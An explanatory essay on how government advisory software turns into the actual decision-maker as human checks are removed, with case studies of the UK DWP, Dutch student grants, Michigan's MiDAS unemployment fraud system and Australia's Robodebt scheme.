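# How advisory tools in government become decision-makers, and how the human checks on them are removed

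## What it means for an advisory tool to become the decision-maker

Governments have used computers to help decide individual cases since at least the 1960s. Software now flags benefit claims for review, scores families and defendants for risk, recommends how many hours of home care a person should get, and drafts decisions. In most of these settings, the law or the agency's own policy leaves the final decision to an official. In some documented cases, from welfare to immigration to federal spending, the software's output later became the decision. Sometimes the rules were rewritten to make this happen, but often it happened without any change to them.

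### One benefits case, from bank to letter

The Department for Work and Pensions pays Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduce the payment, and savings above £16,000 normally end it. Under the *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the department can require a bank to search its records for accounts that receive Universal Credit and meet a set criterion, such as holding more than £16,000. The government wants to reduce the cost of overpaid benefits, which was £9.5 billion in 2024 to 2025.

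A claimant might have £21,000 in a savings account, most of it from a compensation payment that officials must leave out of the count under the benefit rules. DWP calls this a disregard. She is entitled to all the benefit she receives. The bank doesn't know about the disregard, and the law forbids DWP to send banks personal data about claimants. So the bank's search picks out her account, and the bank sends DWP her name, date of birth and account number with a note that she is over the limit. The bank is right about her balance, but the match wrongly suggests that she isn't entitled to the benefit.

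A person could catch the mistake at five points.

1. DWP checks that the account holder and the claimant are the same person, since the search also sweeps in landlords and relatives who receive benefit money on someone's behalf. (DWP leaves open whether a person or a program does this.)
2. Before it suspends or changes a payment, DWP must consider all the relevant information it holds. If the disregard is on file, an official who reads the file stops here.
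3. If the file is silent, DWP contacts her and tells her what information prompted the contact. She can explain.
4. A member of staff decides whether to cut the payment. DWP promises that a human will make any final decision affecting entitlement.
5. Once the letter has gone out, she can ask DWP to look again, normally within one month.

The last of these comes after the damage, and it works only if she understands the letter and replies in time. Much earlier in the process, a senior civil servant approves each notice before it goes to a bank. They help decide what counts as suspicious but never see a claimant.

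The bank search is an *assistive* or *advisory tool*, meaning software that informs an official who makes the decision. It would be an *authoritative tool* if its output settled the case, whether by rule or in practice. A *validation step* is any check between the output and its effect on a person, such as reading the file, ringing an employer or getting a second signature. An *override* occurs when an official replaces the software's output with a different decision, and the *override rate* is the share of cases in which this happens. A low override rate proves little by itself, because it can occur when officials agree with a good tool or when they have stopped reading the files.

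A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must approve each output before it takes effect. *Discretion* is an official's legal power to choose between outcomes in an individual case. The rules already favor the claimant with the compensation money, so she needs someone to look at her case but doesn't need them to use discretion. An *automated decision* is one with legal or similar effect that an agency makes without meaningful human involvement. Laws differ on the exact test, and a good deal of litigation depends on what counts as "meaningful".

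### Four ways authority passes to software

| What changes | In the savings case | Where an outsider could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency deletes the check | The bank's flag produces the letter and nobody reads the file | Procedures, program code |
| The agency or the legislature withdraws the official's power to depart from the output | The official sees the disregard and has no way to act on it | Statutes, regulations, the options on the screen |
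| Departing becomes slower or riskier than agreeing | Confirming the flag takes one click; rejecting it takes a written reason and a supervisor's approval | Workloads, targets, how managers treat mistakes |
| The official keeps full power and stops using it | The official may reject any flag and confirms them all | Override counts, if anyone keeps them; time spent per file |

Only deleting the check or withdrawing officials' power to override the tool leaves a trace in rules or code. If overriding becomes harder, or officials get out of the habit, the text that gives them the decision doesn't change. A lawyer reading the statute, or a minister answering questions about it, would still conclude that a human is in charge. Finding out otherwise requires counting overrides or observing officials at work, and agencies have little incentive to invite either.

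The four can also happen in sequence. For example, once officials always follow the tool's output, paying them looks wasteful, and it becomes easy to argue for removing them.

### From the street to the system

Something like that happened in the Dutch student grants office, and Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced it over several decades in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals with citizens face to face and has real latitude over what they get. Lipsky argued that these employees' small choices together make up the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

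The early grants officials fit the description. They knew many of the students, phoned some of them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts.

The office brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print the officials' decisions. Nobody set out to take the decisions away from the officials, but automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. To print letters from a template, the office had to sort decisions into categories. It then knew which facts each category needed and could collect them on a form. By the early 1980s the computer proposed decisions, which the officials could accept or reject. The officials were formally responsible for the result, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". This puts the office in or near the last row of the table.

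A new law in 1986 completed the shift of decisions from officials to the computer. It spelled out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants. The computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis still call this a *screen-level* bureaucracy, because people entered the data at screens. In the *system-level* bureaucracy that followed from the late 1990s, applicants entered their own data, and the remaining staff built and maintained systems, worked on the help desk or dealt with complaints.

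Dutch traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a speeding case could pass through a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, any of whom could take the circumstances into account. Then the legislature moved most offences into administrative law, and a central agency began issuing fines from camera data without anyone reviewing them first. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver established that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law no longer allowed this. Drivers could still appeal, but here officials lost the power to depart from the set fine as well as the chance to check a case before the fine was issued.

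Officials' discretion over individual cases shrinks from ample to little to none. Bovens and Zouridis argue that it moves to the system designers, who must decide what a vague statutory term means before they can program it. The designers of the student finance system chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. Because a program applies the same reading to every case, a misreading affects all of them until somebody sues, whereas a single official's misreading affects only some.

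The account covers only "decision-making factories", large agencies that apply if/then rules to thousands of similar cases, and leaves open whether policing or teaching would change in the same way. Within those limits it has held up well. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), an update, reports that a computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Software also chose most of the cases that staff did see, by flagging them as fraud risks. There is some contrary evidence. Officials can still influence a decision through how they enter information, and the paper cites research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in such agencies kept some room for interpretation and that the technology hid it from view.

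Their case studies also suggest that putting a rule in code doesn't ensure that people can inspect it. In both the child benefit and tax systems, years of additions had made the decision rules virtually untraceable, even for IT experts.

### Why the checker gets worse

A footnote to the 2002 article describes Groothuis and Svensson's study of officials working with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. The legal quality of decisions rose strongly where the system covered the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it covered only part, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level arrangement, half human and half machine, might be the worst of the three. Most promises of human oversight describe this arrangement.

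This leaning is usually called *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Experiments measuring the bias have had mixed results. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives some less psychological reasons for the same behaviour. Officials may lack the time or skill to judge the case themselves. They may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility, which is sensible for an employee.

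The deeper problem, which is older than any of these systems, is that people lose skills when a machine does the work for them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined process plants and flight decks where a machine did the routine work and a person stood by in case it failed. Bainbridge, a psychologist, used "irony" to mean roughly a solution that increases the problem, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) read her in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they retrieve it often, and they build it by acting and seeing what happens. A person who watches a reliable machine does neither. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

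Requiring people to record their checks does not do much to keep them attentive. The classic remedy was to have operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A compulsory "approve" button is much the same, since an official can press it without considering the decision.

She also argued that when an agency installs a computer because it judges better than people do, the person monitoring it has "an impossible task", because that person has no clear basis for rejecting its judgment.

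Some of this does not apply to a benefits office, where decisions can wait and nobody has to stabilise a reactor in seconds. Checking the software also looks less impossible when the official has information the software lacks. An official can help the woman with the compensation payment by knowing that disregards exist and looking for one, without having to add up balances better than the bank. But that kind of knowledge fades when the flags are usually right. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. An agency that bought the software to save on staff will probably not make that investment.

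### The case for automating anyway

The old grants office could be unfair. Its officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an expert system does not look out of the window, so how a student arrives cannot affect its decision.

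The problem did not end with the 1960s. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an ordinary unemployment agency in which many front-line workers apply many rules. Some people who qualify go unpaid, and some who do not qualify get money. In several American systems that handle huge numbers of cases, the result depends so heavily on who hears the case that Haim calls it "roulette-like". The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), said AI could lower costs and make decisions more consistent and predictable, but noted the worry that it would displace human judgment. On the Dutch evidence, Zouridis and colleagues credit automation with processing benefits much faster and keeping individual officials' prejudices out of decisions about who receives them, although hard cases fared worse.

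Slow human checking hurts people too, as it did recently with Britain's Carer's Allowance. The benefit supports people who look after someone with a disability, and a carer who earns a pound over the limit loses the whole payment. The tax authority sends the Department for Work and Pensions automatic alerts about carers' pay. Liz Sayce, who led an independent review of the resulting debts, told MPs that after 2019 staff looked at only about half of those alerts (UK Parliament transcript). For some carers the debt "just rose and rose". In *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), Sayce called the problem persistent and repeatedly reported. The minister, Stephen Timms, apologised in a Commons debate (Westminster Brief, *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*).

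In this case the software worked, but the validation step failed because DWP did not get through the queue. Human-written guidance also caused a systematic error, with no algorithm involved. In a statement to UK Parliament, the government admitted that its guidance on averaging carers' fluctuating earnings had misstated the law from April 2015 to September 2025.

Still, the carers' case supports automating warnings, not debt recovery. An automatic message telling a carer that her pay had gone over the limit would have spared her months of debt, but automatic recovery would have taken money from her bank account on the basis of bad guidance.

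### Fixed rules and learned models

Many of the systems in this history apply formulas that people wrote, which is not what most people now mean by AI. The Dutch child benefit and tax programs work this way, as did Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against benefit recipients by averaging their annual income. With machine learning, developers instead give the system a large set of examples, and it finds the patterns that predict the outcome they want. Those patterns can reproduce old prejudices. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants from its own past admissions files, and the program discriminated against women and applicants with an immigrant background, as the selectors had.

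Whether a tool uses fixed rules or a learned model affects how errors arise. It matters less for whether anyone catches them, since that depends on staffing, training, legal powers and what happens to an official who disagrees. If anything, fixed rules are easier for a person to check, because an official with the regulations and a calculator can, in principle, redo the sum and find the mistake. A learned model often gives the official a score and no sum to redo. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a speed, that they can follow, even when that is not the most efficient way.

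## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, many without anyone reviewing the case. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. MiDAS applied if/then rules to wage records, accused people of fraud, fined them and started collecting the money.

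### Officials who hesitated

Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only if an intentional misrepresentation or omission caused her to be overpaid. An overpayment can be calculated, but deciding whether she meant to deceive anyone takes judgment, and before MiDAS the agency's officials made that decision. The same court's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes an older system that "required human discretion" and gave claimants specific facts about the allegation. Its questionnaire warned people that the agency would find fraud if they didn't reply, and it let them answer that the overpayment was a mistake.

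CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy the state hired in 2010, told the agency to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the consequences too punitive. The staff may have been right, since Michigan demanded repayment of any overpayment of $500 or more plus a penalty of four times the amount, and a mistaken finding could ruin someone.

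CSG still wanted an examiner to make the decision. Under its proposal, the system would recommend an outcome, and the examiner would need a manager's approval to reject it. But the state's request for bids, which CSG helped to develop, called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It also asked for automatic decisions when people failed to answer the agency's questions. The agency built the fully automated version.

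Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In 2011, state auditors estimated that missed overpayments and fraud had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). That March, the governor signed a bill that shortened benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for fraud-detection software. The agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud around the time it introduced MiDAS, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

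Fraud findings also brought in money. The fund that receives penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget, Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). This is weak evidence of motive, since the agency had ordered the software before most of the money came in. But the state was profiting from the findings and had little reason to re-examine them.

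### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

The district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* sets out how a case moved through the system.

1. MiDAS compared employers' quarterly wage reports with the weeks in which people drew benefits, and flagged any overlap. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did with annual income.
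2. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. It didn't tell them what the agency suspected. People who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email telling them to check their online account. The system searched six years of claims, so some of them had long since stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to look.
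3. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency. It recorded the same for anyone who ticked "I needed the money", or who answered that somebody else had filed or certified the claim for them, even if they had also denied giving false information.
4. MiDAS issued notices demanding repayment, a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, and interest at 1% a month. Two of the notices had the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency believed the person had acted on purpose.
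5. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then claimed the person's tax refunds. If those didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, drew benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. She didn't answer the questionnaire. A year later the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She was partly to blame for missing the agency's messages. She admitted deleting its emails, and somebody opened her online account 22 times while the case was pending. But ignoring email is poor evidence that someone lied about losing a job. The agency reversed the fraud finding in 2017.

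Appeals, which were meant to catch mistakes like this, worked badly for people who learned of the debt only when their tax refund disappeared. Brian Russell, an electrician who found out this way, told Undark that he called the agency "probably hundreds of times" and finally reached someone, only to learn he had missed the deadline. State auditors found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

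### The work that officials stopped doing

When the agency ended automatic findings in August 2015, it said that trained staff would now investigate every fraud case, contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information, and make the determination themselves. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) repeats that description. The fully automatic cases had lacked all of these steps, and the most important loss was the judgment about intent. MiDAS was not programmed to tell whether a person had meant to mislead anyone, so the agency's rules relied on a failure to respond or a ticked box instead.

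MiDAS could also find someone guilty of fraud without anyone reading their file. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS could not read, and the fraud finding went ahead as if he had sent nothing. A judge reversed it in January 2015. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported quitting his job, and an agency representative conceded at his hearing that he had committed no fraud. In April 2014, the judge in his case blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The Detroit Free Press found these rulings through a records request, and Government Technology republished its report as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

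Staff could still open a case, type in a mailed reply or make the final determination. The case log showed a staff username or, when the software had acted, the word "batch". But staff who made determinations used the same logic trees as the software. The companies that worked on MiDAS argued in court that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, and called automatic adjudication a "myth". The district court thought this missed the point, because an unanswered questionnaire produced a finding of fraud whether an employee or the program applied the rules.

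Michigan took authority from its officials by removing the human check in some cases and leaving an official in place with nothing to decide in others. Neither change appeared in the statute, which throughout this period required the agency to designate "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts. The district court observed that MiDAS was clearly not one.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director, switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after employees told her that the system was finding fraud in matters such as late filing. When a federal Labor Department official warned in September that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud, Moffet-Massey still defended the practice, replying that her staff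 had found no such limit in the regulations. The department's formal report in November found that the agency had broken federal law.

### What the state's reviews found

The agency was slow to review its fraud findings. The governor's office first said that state law barred the agency from reopening cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, the congressman who pressed for the reviews, said federal officials disagreed (Michigan Public, 2016). The agency then reviewed the findings in stages.

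| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Some staff involvement, to May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Resolved by computer, final count, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 43,928 of 62,784 fraud findings, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact 2016 count. The agency published the interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and the final ones in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination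 cases* (2017).

Reviewers reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff, about half the rate for findings made by the computer alone. That is still a very high rate for accusations of fraud, and the reasons for the reversals help to explain it. In 72% of the staff-involved reversals counted by May 2017, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, so the claimant appeared to have worked every week while drawing benefits. An official who followed the rules carefully would have confirmed the mistake unless they asked the employer for weekly figures. In another 15%, the reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, which the original staff might also have done. In 5%, there had been no overpayment.

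Comparing the two groups isn't a controlled test of human review, because the agency never assigned cases to them at random. Staff-involved cases included contact with the claimant, while many computer-only findings rested on an unanswered questionnaire. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. That rule alone would push the computer-only reversal rate towards 100%, even if some of the claimants who didn't reply had lied. The reviewers also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. A reversal might therefore mean that the claimant was innocent, or only that the agency couldn't prove its case.

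Even the number of cases in each group is uncertain. The final review classed nearly two thirds of the cases as resolved by computer, but the district court records an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings were potentially adjudicated automatically. The first share is about four times the second, a gap that shows the agency was not supervising its human checks very closely.

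In most of the cases they reversed in the final review, the reviewers found that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS often correctly identified overpayments, but the penalties depended on intent, which it had no way to assess.

### The 93% and the 40,000

The 93% error rate applies to the 22,427 computer-only cases in the 2016 review, not to every fraud finding of the period. But the agency's own director told the state auditors that the whole system had a 93% error rate, in a letter that also described a $78 million replacement (Dale, 2023).

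People also often credit the figure to Michigan's Auditor General, as a federal appeals court did in 2019. Later that year, the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that their numbers came from news articles. The attribution may stem from a separate finding by the auditors. WDET's *Levin* (2016) reported that they had found the computer wrong in more than 90% of the cases that people appealed.

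The 40,000 figure was originally a count of people under review. In February 2017 the agency was checking about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents. Carr writes that the system wrongly accused approximately 40,000 people, and Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, gives the same number and applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings. The confusion is understandable, because the Michigan Governor's Office later reported, in *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), that the agency had reversed its findings against nearly 40,000 residents. By then the review had grown to cover 49,910 people, so those cleared came from a larger group than the one the agency was counting in early 2017.

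### Settlements and lawsuits

Claimants first sued in federal court in April 2015, in Zynda v. Arwood. The state settled in February 2017 and agreed to review the old findings and suspend collection under the automated system. Most of the other terms, set out in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), restored ordinary precautions. The agency would send fraud determinations by mail as well as email, obtain wage records that tied earnings to particular weeks, and wait for an appeal to finish before collecting. The legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies and cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%.

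Winning damages for past harm was harder. Cahoo and four others sued the companies and individual officials in 2017, hoping to represent everyone whose fraud case had gone through MiDAS, a group of 67,740 people according to a state spreadsheet. The district court saw "strong evidence" that the system failed basic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes someone's property, but it refused to certify the class. One reason was that the amount of human input varied from case to case, even though that input had done little to protect claimants.

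In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court in 2023 granted immunity to Moffet-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the case. The four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped drawing benefits when the agency accused them of fraud, and each had some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The judges held that no earlier case clearly made those procedures unlawful, but they did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Claims against two of the companies were still pending.

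Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, nearly nine years after the class action Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency began. Many others got no share. Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the deadline to contest a finding.

### Reading food-aid files in 2026

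Michigan now uses AI on another benefit, the federal food-aid program SNAP. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state health department, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that a new tool reads cases line by line. Staff could review only a small share by hand. With the tool, he said, the department could scan every case before paying benefits and pick out those most likely to contain a payment error. The software uses Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

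The department says that the tool only flags discrepancies and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. It also has staff verify the information that another program extracts from scanned documents such as pay stubs. It tells applicants that it may check their information through data matching and review. As described, the tool is advisory and close to what CSG proposed for unemployment claims before the agency chose full automation.

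Some of the old pressures have returned. A 2025 federal law makes states pay a share of food aid costs based on their payment error rate. That rate doesn't measure fraud, although Knezek also told the senators that the tool helps target the cases "most likely for fraud". The rate also excludes wrongful denials. A caseworker can therefore add to the state's bill by dismissing a correct flag, but not by rejecting an eligible family because of a false one.

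## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015 to 2019

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients without a proper legal basis. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

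Robodebt relied on *income averaging*. Software took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, much as Michigan did with quarterly wages. It then compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person didn't disprove it, the software calculated a debt.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was in charge of benefits policy and legislation, and its staff doubted from the start that averaging was legal.

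### What compliance officers used to do

DHS had been matching its records against employers' reports to the tax office since 2004. Each year it found roughly 300,000 mismatches and investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk of overpayment, according to Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. An investigation went like this:

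1. A compliance officer read the file and, if necessary, contacted the person. Some mismatches ended here. Someone might have declared wages from "Maccas", for example, while the tax office had the company's proper name.
2. If an overpayment still looked possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof.
3. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer used the department's legal powers to demand payroll records from the employer.
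4. The officer entered the pay for each fortnight into a calculator and decided whether there was a debt. A 10% penalty could follow if the person had no reasonable excuse for failing to report the income.

The fortnightly figures were essential because the law set each payment by what the person earned in that fortnight. Tax data normally gave only a total for the year. Officers could average that total across fortnights, but only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. Their guidelines warned that averaging could give the wrong answer for people who worked part of the year or had uneven earnings, which is true of many people on benefits.

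### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports that she earned nothing in those months. Her pay for the Australian financial year, which starts in July, is 13 × $1,000 = $13,000.

If her employer has told the tax office that she worked there all year, the software divides $13,000 by 26 and gets $500 a fortnight. It assigns that amount to the 13 fortnights she spent on benefit as well as the 13 she spent at work. Say the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight (invented rates, to keep the sum simple). Then:

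- supposed overpayment per fortnight: ($500 − $100) × 0.5 = $200
- supposed debt: 13 × $200 = $2,600
- with the 10% penalty: $2,860

She owes nothing. The software has moved half her wages into months when she had none.

Averaging does no harm when pay is steady. It would also have done no harm here if the employer had given the right dates, because the software averaged pay over the reported period of employment. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year, so a student who worked two weeks in each holiday could appear in the tax data as having one unbroken job. Averaging could also understate a debt, and Glenn found that some people benefited from it.

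Ms H, a complainant in Glenn's report, had almost exactly this problem. She left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits, telling Centrelink she had stopped work. The tax data recorded her as working for the business all year. In 2016 she received a bill for $5,874.53, which DHS eventually reduced to zero.

### Five changes to the checks

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. The Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), lists five differences between the scheme and the old process.

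| Under Robodebt | What happened to the check |
|---|---|
| DHS treated the employer's annual figure as its main evidence and acted on it unconfirmed | DHS dropped the request to the employer for fortnightly pay |
| Recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and perhaps a penalty | The work of gathering evidence moved from the officer to the recipient |
| Software averaged the income whenever it had no acceptable alternative | No officer considered whether averaging suited the person's work |
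| Nearly everything happened online | DHS removed the conversation in which an officer might hear an innocent explanation |
| DHS went back about five years instead of reviewing each year as it came | The recipient's new task became much harder, because the evidence was old |

The second and fifth changes were especially bad together. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and now they needed payslips from 2010. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. DHS could still compel employers to produce payroll records but had stopped doing so, and recipients had no such power. Ms H's former employer had changed hands several times. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the business, staff told her that this was her responsibility.

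The number of cases also rose, with DHS planning about 783,000 interventions in 2016-17, roughly 39 times the old annual number. The old process had taken the most suspicious mismatches first, so the new cases were weaker on average. The Royal Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

### The savings and the missing legal warning

In late 2014 DHS counted 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three financial years. According to an internal email, DHS had the staff for about 30,000 reviews a year, so clearing the mismatches by the old method would have taken nearly 29 years. By January 2015 they were valued at $1.2 billion in a draft briefing for ministers. Both documents appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of five officials and a minister referred by the Royal Commission.

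To save as much as planned, DHS had to keep its staff out of most cases. The Royal Commission called this "vital to the anticipated savings". The budget package that contained the scheme promised to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure, so putting an officer back into each case would have created a budget shortfall.

The legal problem was already known. DSS officials heard about the idea in October 2014. One later said she had found it risible, and another said it had made him want to swear, but neither told DHS. In November a DSS policy officer advised that averaging did not accord with the legislation. He found it "unclear how a DHS delegate", meaning an official with the legal power to decide, "could validly make a determination" of a debt on that basis. In December a DSS lawyer advised only that such a debt might not be consistent with the law.

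A DHS briefing in February 2015 warned ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law, and Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved further work on that basis. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated instead that no legislation was necessary and that DHS would assess income as before. It didn't mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

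The two inquiries disagree about how this happened. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, engaged in corrupt conduct by telling DSS officials that the scheme would not use averaging when he knew that averaging was central to it. On its account, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, accepted DHS's assurances. The Royal Commission had found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. The number of reviews was identical, and the expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The Royal Commission's point is strong, since it is hard to see where else the money could have come from.

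They also differ over Morrison. The Royal Commission, as quoted by Beach, concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the warning had disappeared. The anti-corruption investigators cleared him of corruption and thought he could rely on his department, which had sent him 51 budget proposals that year. Either way, Cabinet members who read the proposal could not have known what they were approving. An honest version would have asked parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received their benefits.

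### Staff first, then software

DHS tested the process on about 2,600 people in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates these pilots from April, after Cabinet approved the scheme, although Glenn understood that they came before the approval.

Nearly 70% of the pilot cases produced a debt, with an average of about $2,546. Only about 40% of people contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those accepted the annual tax figure. DHS used averaging both for the roughly 60% who didn't reply and for the roughly 20% who accepted the figure, so based on the pilots, about 80% of cases were likely to rely on averaging. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

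Few people in the pilots appealed. That should have reassured nobody, given how many hadn't answered the first letter.

An interim phase began on 1 July 2015, eight weeks before DHS finished its report on the pilots. Staff took on 100,000 cases and did by hand what the software would later do. They no longer asked employers for records. If someone didn't reply within 21 days, or replied incompletely, an officer averaged the tax figure and raised a debt.

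So a person made the decision in each of these cases, but it had the same legal flaw as the automated decisions. DHS had replaced the officers' judgment with a rule a year before it replaced the officers with an automated system. Still, people who responded in this phase spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to their explanation, judge it and enter the right figures. Glenn thought DHS had failed to recognise how much that mattered.

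The online system started with about 1,000 people in July 2016. In September DHS moved to full automation and began sending 20,000 letters a week. The letters asked people to go online and "confirm" their income. DHS had left the compliance team's phone number off them so that people would use the website, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Because the debts were old, many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Some people first heard about their debt from a debt collector.

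People who replied could also be billed for money they didn't owe. A security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S confirmed his annual income because the total was right. Nobody had told him that the software would spread it over fortnights in which he hadn't worked, and he got a bill for $3,777.43. After he supplied more detail, DHS cut the debt to zero.

Staff still handled some cases, mainly when the software rejected someone's evidence or a person asked for a reassessment. This was a poor safeguard. When Ms H sent in bank statements and an employment contract, a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked all year and closed the reassessment, so she had to go back again.

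### The Ombudsman's "accurate" debts

By January 2017, newspapers were carrying many stories of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there were reports of a young man's suicide. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paused the system while the Ombudsman's office investigated. In April, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, reported that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS".

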